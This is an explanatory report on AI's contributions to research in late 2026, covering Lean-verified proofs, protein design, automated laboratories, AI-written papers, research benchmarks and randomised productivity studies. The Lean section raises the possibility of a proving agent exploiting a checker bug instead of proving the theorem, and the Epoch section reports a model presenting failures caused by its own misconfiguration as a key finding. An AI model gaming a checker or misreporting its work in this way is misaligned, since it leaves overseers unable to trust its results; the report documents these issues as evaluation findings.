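The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single vertical line, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. If it is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard prediction by at most roughly the square root of x. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the hypothesis would limit the error to roughly 100 million.

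In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), or 100 trillion in the example, which is a weak bound in practice but the first of its kind. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

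On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining it. He had found the proof with internal Claude models. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a decisive suggestion near the end of the argument.

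Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the proof at once, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that by that evening all 175,187 modules had compiled and two independently written kernels had accepted the whole proof, one in under 28 minutes.

A day after the proof's release, its correctness was no longer in doubt, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers then examined an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the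 original files.

They used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published two accounts of faults in its kernel in August 2026, and AI agents have turned out to be very good at finding such faults. An agent told to prove a theorem might in principle exploit a bug instead, though Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker's method cannot accept a false theorem. The software that builds and runs con-leche could still have faults, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. A false proof would have to get past all of these programs.

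None of these checks explains why the theorem is true. Sutherland told Scientific American that much work remains to understand the proof in detail, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also sees practical reasons for understanding proofs. He knows of no direct application of OpenAI's October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could put some to use. Lean has made one part of verification easy, but people or AI systems still have to read and explain the proofs.

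Some Lean experts worry that the easier part of formalization could now get too far ahead of the rest. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) would welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they think a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

### Failures, costs and the choice of problem

A verified proof shows that an AI system can solve a problem, but not how often it would succeed. A few teams have also published their failures.

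Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports on mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions by rewriting computer programs, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises another group's work on an agent that proposes proofs and checks each step in Lean. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated success figures for OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and the company described 63% of the 372 successes as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

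| Attempt | Problems tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, improving on the best known answer | 67 | 23 | 34% |
| Agent with Lean, open Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Agent with Lean, conjectures about integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release, any reported progress | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

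These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each team chose its own problems and a slightly better numerical bound is a much smaller achievement than a full proof. Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The gap between 45% and 9% shows how much a rate depends on the list of problems and the computing used on each.

Leech and colleagues estimate that the October successes took an average of about three hours of computing each, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model's makers paid for nearly 11 attempts per success, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success cost more like $1,100 to $11,000. That is still small compared with a mathematician's salary for a year's work on a problem. These figures leave out the cost of training the model and the time people spent choosing problems and checking answers. They also don't apply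 to the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says came from a different procedure.

OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of its results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). It published the prompts for only ten of them, so in most cases outsiders have to take the company's word for how much help the model had. They can check the proofs, however. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics. Its solution of one famous question, whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has solutions in fractions, relied on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed, and an error in either would have invalidated it.

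These results also draw on past human work that a list of authors doesn't record. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems that he and Sabine Braun had used and Hannah Alpert had extended. Credit became a public dispute in September, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow. Rumours about where the proof came from had already spread among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same equations, had held back a result because it had not yet been verified in Lean, which can check whether a proof is correct but not who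 thought of it, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

One way to avoid selecting problems that favour AI is to fix the list without looking at which ones AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking reflects what mathematicians were already writing about, so no company could have picked it to make its model look good. However, frequent mention is only a rough guide to importance, and the count includes problems that people solved with heavy use of AI.

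Most of what AI systems now produce in mathematics is general proof, although the first two cases might suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372.

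AI has made less progress on elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. The rank of a curve measures how many independent points with fractional coordinates it has. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Anyone can check a record by testing that the listed points are independent. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and that nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Faster searches can find more examples, but a list of examples cannot settle that question.

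Tao (2026) raises a different concern, that good open problems are scarce. Anyone can invent an open question, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from answering most such questions. If AI systems use up the fruitful problems faster than mathematicians can pose new ones, choosing what to work on becomes a larger part of research. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep their advantage longest at that stage.

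### Proteins and new materials

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so new protein designs have to be tested in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with reasoning and code. Specialised biology models had usually done this work, and here they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The goal was proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

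A laboratory had to make about nine proteins for every one that worked. That rate is usable because laboratories can make and test many small proteins at once, and the test gives a fairly clear result. But the test establishes less than a proof check in Lean does, because it shows only that a protein binds its target in a tube. The protein may also bind to other things, fail inside a cell or provoke an immune reaction. Each possibility needs its own experiment, and the later ones can take years.

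At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software also interpreted the test results. Robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and scanned the products with X-rays. The software compared each X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target material, and if the match was poor, the system tried another recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

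Leeman and colleagues (2024) went through the same data by hand in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had two main objections. The automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and a trained chemist would have rejected some of its matches. The predictions also assumed that each element keeps to its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two similar metals often share positions at random. Many of the "new" compounds were probably known disordered materials.

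Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots did carry out the syntheses, and that claim has held up better than the claim that the products were new. The laboratory had automated its checking as well as its production, so its errors were published along with its results. The critique, which needed specialists in crystallography, came out about three months after the original paper.

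### Systems that write the whole paper

Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that carries out a machine-learning project from idea to manuscript. Machine learning suits such a system because experiments in the field run entirely on computers.

A person gives the system a broad topic. An LLM proposes research ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new, then writes and runs code for an experiment. In the later version of the system, this stage is a branching search in which the system tries several versions of the code, repairs some that crash, and builds further experiments on those with the best results. It plots the data, and a model that can read images criticises the figures. Next the LLM drafts the paper section by section and looks up references. Last, an automated reviewer scores the manuscript as a conference referee would.

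The team submitted three of these manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, the AI conference, with the organisers' agreement. Referees knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a training method had not helped, received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's usual bar. The other two fell below it. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had planned.

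This result is weaker evidence than acceptance at the main conference would be. Workshops accept most submissions and often welcome preliminary or negative results. The team also chose the three manuscripts from a larger set, so one in three is not the system's success rate. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference and found mistakes in citations. Unlike a Lean check or a binding test, a referee's score is an opinion about the paper and doesn't directly test its claims.

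Oh and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written papers can make claims that don't follow from their evidence. This can be hard to see on a first reading. Suppose a new method beats the old one on two data sets out of five, and the conclusion says that it "consistently improves performance". Every number in the table may be right and every reference real, so a referee will catch the error only by comparing the conclusion with the table. A long paper may contain dozens of claims that need the same check. Human authors overclaim too, but a person who ran the experiments usually knows which results were disappointing.

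### How many checks each true result needs

If one candidate in ten is right, roughly the rate for both OpenAI's October mathematics and its protein designs, someone has to check about ten candidates to find one that holds up. Checking ten maps like the Jacobian counterexample takes a few minutes of computing. Ten Lean proofs need more computing, and a person has to read ten statements. Ten proteins need a batch of laboratory tests, and ten new materials need ten careful readings of X-ray data. If a specialist takes two days to rerun and examine a machine-learning paper, finding one sound paper takes twenty days of skilled work.

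Who selects the results worth keeping also differs between fields. OpenAI could discard most of its failed attempts before publishing, and a company that designs proteins can test them in its own laboratory. A group with an automated paper-writing system has much less reason to be as strict. An early version of The AI Scientist produced a paper for about $15, far less than an afternoon of a referee's time would cost. Lu and colleagues chose three manuscripts to submit, but someone less scrupulous could submit everything the system writes and leave the selection to the referees.

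## Tests of AI systems on research tasks, and measured speed-ups at AI companies

A task test counts failures as well as successes, unlike an announced discovery. Its designers collect real research tasks, estimate how long each would take a person, have an AI system attempt them all, and have a grader decide which attempts succeeded. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

Test designers use the estimated time a human would need as a rough measure of difficulty, because a longer task usually offers more chances to go wrong. The choice of grader matters at least as much. A computer can check a number against an answer key, but someone has to judge whether a research plan is good, which is slow and expensive. Test designers therefore tend to prefer tasks with definite answers, which make up only part of research.

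### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI can measure agents on everyday work because its researchers delegate tasks to coding agents all day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which published its latest results in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If agents made fatal mistakes at a steady rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would fall to 21%. The reported rate was 35%, perhaps because agents often recover from mistakes or because researchers delegate only the more suitable long tasks.

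Coding agents' success depends heavily on the task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations in which a new model learns) but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

This spread makes the trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks throughout, and researchers delegated nothing else. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the actual rise. A shift towards harder tasks would hide some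 of the improvement.

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, describes how the company grades such tasks. An AI classifier looks through the sessions for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, so the published success rate will be too high if researchers quietly abandon many failed attempts. The human times are also estimates, since nobody timed people doing the same tasks by hand. In the six months before the report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unaided successes is a much stricter standard.

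How much time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and the time it takes to instruct it and check its work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. If instructing and checking take 20 minutes, a 46% success rate cuts her average time from 180 minutes to about 117. If they take an hour, her average falls only to 157. With a 25% success rate and an hour of instructing and checking, she would need 195 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. In this example, delegation saves time only if instructing and checking take less than the success rate times the length of the task, which is 45 minutes at 25% and 142 minutes at 79%. A failed attempt can still be a useful starting point, which would make delegation somewhat more attractive.

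Researchers at OpenAI evidently think AI agents are worth using. In October their agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with 3.1 for each human workday in mid-August. But runtime is a poor measure of quality. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though agents helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

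OpenAI has an interest in these numbers because it sells the agents and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also grades the agents with its own software. The other figures are somewhat easier to believe because OpenAI published the 25% figure, but outsiders can't rerun a test on private work.

### Fifty physics calculations

Theoretical physics offers tasks with answers that a computer can check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems whose solutions nobody could look up or guess. They collected 50 problems in eleven areas, from fluid flow to gravitation. A leading expert would typically need a day or less to solve one, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality would need considerably longer.

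One problem concerns the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising. A published paper calculates it for a model universe with five dimensions, and the problem asks for the four-dimensional case. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them numerically and read off the answer. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker agents failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

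Physicists often express a result as a formula, and the same formula can be written in many ways. Chandra and colleagues therefore added numerical values to the problems so that every answer was a number. Each of five agents tried all 50 problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost per problem with web search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
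| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

As recently as February 2025, AI models left most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* unsolved (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025). GPT-6 Astra was tested on only 50 problems in a single run, so its true success rate could be as low as about 89%, and the gaps between the two columns of scores may be due to chance. Web search apparently made little difference. Many of the problems depend on formulas from earlier papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the literature.

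GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several more problems wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions matched its answers. The original answer key was therefore less reliable than the best agent, even though specialists had chosen the problems because the answers were simple to verify. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so agreement between an expert and an agent is not always independent confirmation.

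Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that the results are new and some are publishable, but the techniques already exist. They had advised contributors to publish answers to important open questions instead of donating them. The team is almost entirely academic, though one of its two coordinators works at Google DeepMind. Google's model came third, so there is little sign that this affiliation affected the result.

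### Work that Epoch's staff would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same checklists that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist items on average.

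Newer models were given the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Hong reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about letting a model choose among its own drafts.

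In one such error from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. To spot the error, somebody would have to ask why so many answers were missing and check the settings.

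The 65% average doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues point out that models may pass the easier items, such as suggesting a promising direction, and fail the harder ones, such as designing an experiment that someone could run. A person who submitted any of this work would have been asked to revise it. The all-or-nothing standard is also strict, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent items would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

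Epoch's choice of tasks makes AI look worse in one respect. The team had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test that drops each task once they can do it. The staff also had some personal stake in the result, because they were judging whether software could replace them, but Epoch published its examples of failure, so readers can judge some of them.

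### Definite answers and open judgement

Almost the same models therefore solved 98% of one set of research tasks and none of another, mainly because the two sets differed in how much of the work had been done before the model started. In *TheoPhysEval*, an expert had picked a question worth asking, established that it had an answer and reduced it to a calculation. Epoch's tasks left many of those choices to the model. Hong and colleagues found the same split within their test, where the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

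A physics answer succeeds if its final number is right, even if the method is clumsy, but an Epoch report has to be right, well chosen and clear to readers.

*PHYRD* (2026), another test in theoretical physics, comes closer to separating calculation from understanding. It has 63 problems in which a model must derive a published result and 43 in which the theoretical conditions are changed and the model must work out what follows. On the changed problems, giving models tools greatly reduced their calculation errors, but conceptual errors, such as setting up the wrong integral, stayed at about the same level.

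AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar difficulties in machine learning. Its writers, known for their scepticism about runaway AI progress, discuss how that might have influenced them. They recruited collaborators who don't all share their views and published the disagreements. They call their findings tentative because the sample was small.

Chandra and colleagues also offer observations from their own experience that they say they can't quantify. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, but current agents are poor at this. When asked to invent problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. Agents are changing quickly, so these observations may not hold for long. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

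### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Success on research tasks doesn't show how much faster a whole research organisation works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall pace of research at Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

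METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch maintains, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

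Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. That gap could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

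The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of released models could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes AI is dangerously close to improving itself, takes the result as confirmation. Benchmarks are also losing some of their value, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

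The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. On one reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the ratio, and without it Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR had access to figures on computing and headcount, which matter because buying more chips or hiring more people should also speed a company up.

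The timing offers some support for the view that AI contributed to the speed-up. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. But the speed-up began in late 2025, before Claude led much of the work by this measure. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced that early part.

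Researchers can also estimate AI's effect on research output from how much code they write. METR (2026) discussed this calculation in a July note. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and code output then grew eightfold, a standard economic formula implies that research output would grow by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The formula assumes that researchers can make up for a shortage of other work by producing more code. If each project instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work went no faster, useful code output could at most double. Most of the new code in an eightfold rise would then be adding little. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

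Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could share its broad conclusions and list what it had to leave out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would best show whether the pace can continue or whether other kinds of research could match it.

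METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

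### What a university could expect

AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit from their own tools. Their experiments run on computers they own, and an agent can start an experiment, monitor it and read the result using only files and commands. Benchmark scores are available within hours, and researchers can build on a result without first getting it through peer review. Even so, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, along with computing power.

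Most university laboratories have slower steps than AI companies do. Researchers must wait for bacteria to grow, recruit patients for clinical studies, and sometimes spend months getting approval to use medical records. Peer review follows. If a laboratory spends a third of its time on analysis and writing, speeding up only those tasks can make its work at most 1.5 times as fast. A twofold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore a poor forecast for a microbiology department. It also measures how fast models improve on benchmarks, and biology has no comparable running measure of progress.

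The gains in troubleshooting should extend to many other fields, where scientists lose days to software that won't run. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The gains in well-defined calculations should extend to other fields too. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 50 physics problems cost about $116 at list prices, which almost any department could afford. Chandra and colleagues expect more advanced problems to need greater resources, and they worry about access in a field where theorists have long needed little money.

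Using agents all day costs far more. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, several times what most universities pay a professor. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A company pays less than list price to run its own models, an option universities don't have.

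The physics result also affects how universities train researchers. Supervisors have often given new students a known calculation to adapt, as an exercise and a chance at a first original result. Chandra and colleagues think this is no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that the student is there to learn the method. An agent could produce the answer in an afternoon, but the student would still need to know enough to notice if it had used a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem.

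None of these tests compares similar researchers working with and without AI. Surveying researchers is easier, but METR (2026) noted in May that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments. That month METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Self-reported gains are about two or four times, and the reports that contain these figures include warnings about relying on them. In July METR (2026) wrote that comparing productivity with and without AI would be ideal, but that it is very difficult to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately.

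## Randomised experiments with working researchers

Comparing researchers who use AI with those who don't is misleading, because the two groups probably differed before either had the tools. If there were 100 prolific scientists who each wrote six papers a year and 100 others who each wrote two, and 80 of the prolific ones but only 20 of the others started using AI, AI users would average 5.2 papers and non-users 2.8, even if the tools had no effect. Some of the threefold gap in publications that Hao and colleagues found between AI users and non-users could have arisen this way. Random assignment removes this problem. With enough people, both groups contain similar proportions of prolific scientists, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the AI.

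### AI comments on 31,020 preprints

Most earlier field experiments on scientists were small or confined to one field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 34,340 arXiv preprints posted between January and June 2024, sorted into 150 fields. Within each field, the researchers randomly chose which papers would receive AI feedback. An LLM system commented on the research in those papers, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. Their authors received an email with a private link to the comments, while authors in the control group received nothing.

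The emails went out in June and August, between one and five months after the papers first appeared. Wang and colleagues excluded 3,320 papers that already had a new version by then, because the comments could not have prompted those revisions. This does not bias the comparison, since neither group had been contacted when the revisions were posted. The exclusion left 15,542 papers with feedback and 15,478 without.

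In the following month, authors who got the email posted 0.044 revisions per paper, compared with 0.039 in the control group. Wang and colleagues report this as a 12.55% increase. That is one extra revision for every 200 papers, or about 78 in the whole experiment. The result is only narrowly statistically significant. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate.

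The effect is small partly because the average includes authors who never opened the email. If only one in ten authors read the comments, and the email affected nobody else, the effect on those who read them would be ten times the average, or one extra revision for every 20 papers.

The effect was clearest among authors who probably have less access to expert criticism. The h-index in the table is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

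| Group | Increase in revisions | Increase in later LLM text |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country with English as an official language | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Authors with a lower h-index | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Authors earlier in their careers | 18.9% | 6.2% |

For the opposite groups, such as senior authors, the estimates were small and could easily be zero. That doesn't prove that senior authors benefit less, because an effect this close to the limit of what an experiment can detect may be statistically significant in one half of the sample and not in the other by chance. The four rows also overlap, since many early-career authors have a low h-index, so they are not independent evidence. The contrast by language is the most convincing, because the estimate for the English-speaking group was almost exactly zero.

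For the second column, Wang and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on the abstracts of preprints written over the next twelve months by authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of LLM use. The estimated LLM share was 0.150 for authors who had received feedback and 0.142 for the others. The detector makes mistakes, but random assignment should have spread them evenly over both groups. The control group reached 0.142 without feedback, so nearly all of the LLM text in the feedback group's abstracts would have been there anyway.

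It is less clear why the email had any effect. Wang and colleagues did not send the control group a placebo, such as an email with no comments, because they thought authors would dismiss it as spam. The email may therefore have only reminded authors to upload corrected versions they already had. Against this, Wang and colleagues point out that the extra revisions tended to change the substance of papers, such as their treatment of ethics or novelty, more than spelling and format, though they call that analysis exploratory. The later rise in LLM use also suggests that the email was more than a reminder, but seeing what an LLM can do might encourage people to try one whether or not its comments were good.

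Revision is also a poor measure of quality, because an author may add a paragraph to satisfy a mistaken comment. To find out whether the papers improved, experts would have to compare the old and new versions without knowing which authors had received feedback. Wang and colleagues worry that criticism could narrow to the same few recommendations if everyone consults similar models. The experiment would now be harder to repeat because many authors in a new control group would already have asked an LLM for criticism, although today's models would write better comments than those of 2024. Wang and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Thakkar and colleagues that gave LLM feedback to referees instead of authors.

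### Experienced developers who slowed down

METR, the nonprofit that assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, had tried to measure working time directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects. They are not scientists, but much of modern research consists of similar work on code that a team has built up over years. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

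Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computerised coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look good by splitting one job into several. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

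Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more instructing the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: developers trusted the tools too much, the AI was unreliable, the projects were large, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of them, and the developers already knew the code very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks the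 developers knew better.

With only 16 developers, the 95% confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI runs from 2% to 39%. The finding is also specific to its setting and date. Becker and colleagues warned that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot, and that better models could reverse the result. The finding is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's effect on speed. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a good reason to doubt self-reported time savings.

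### When few people will work without AI

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

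The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI harder to accept. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

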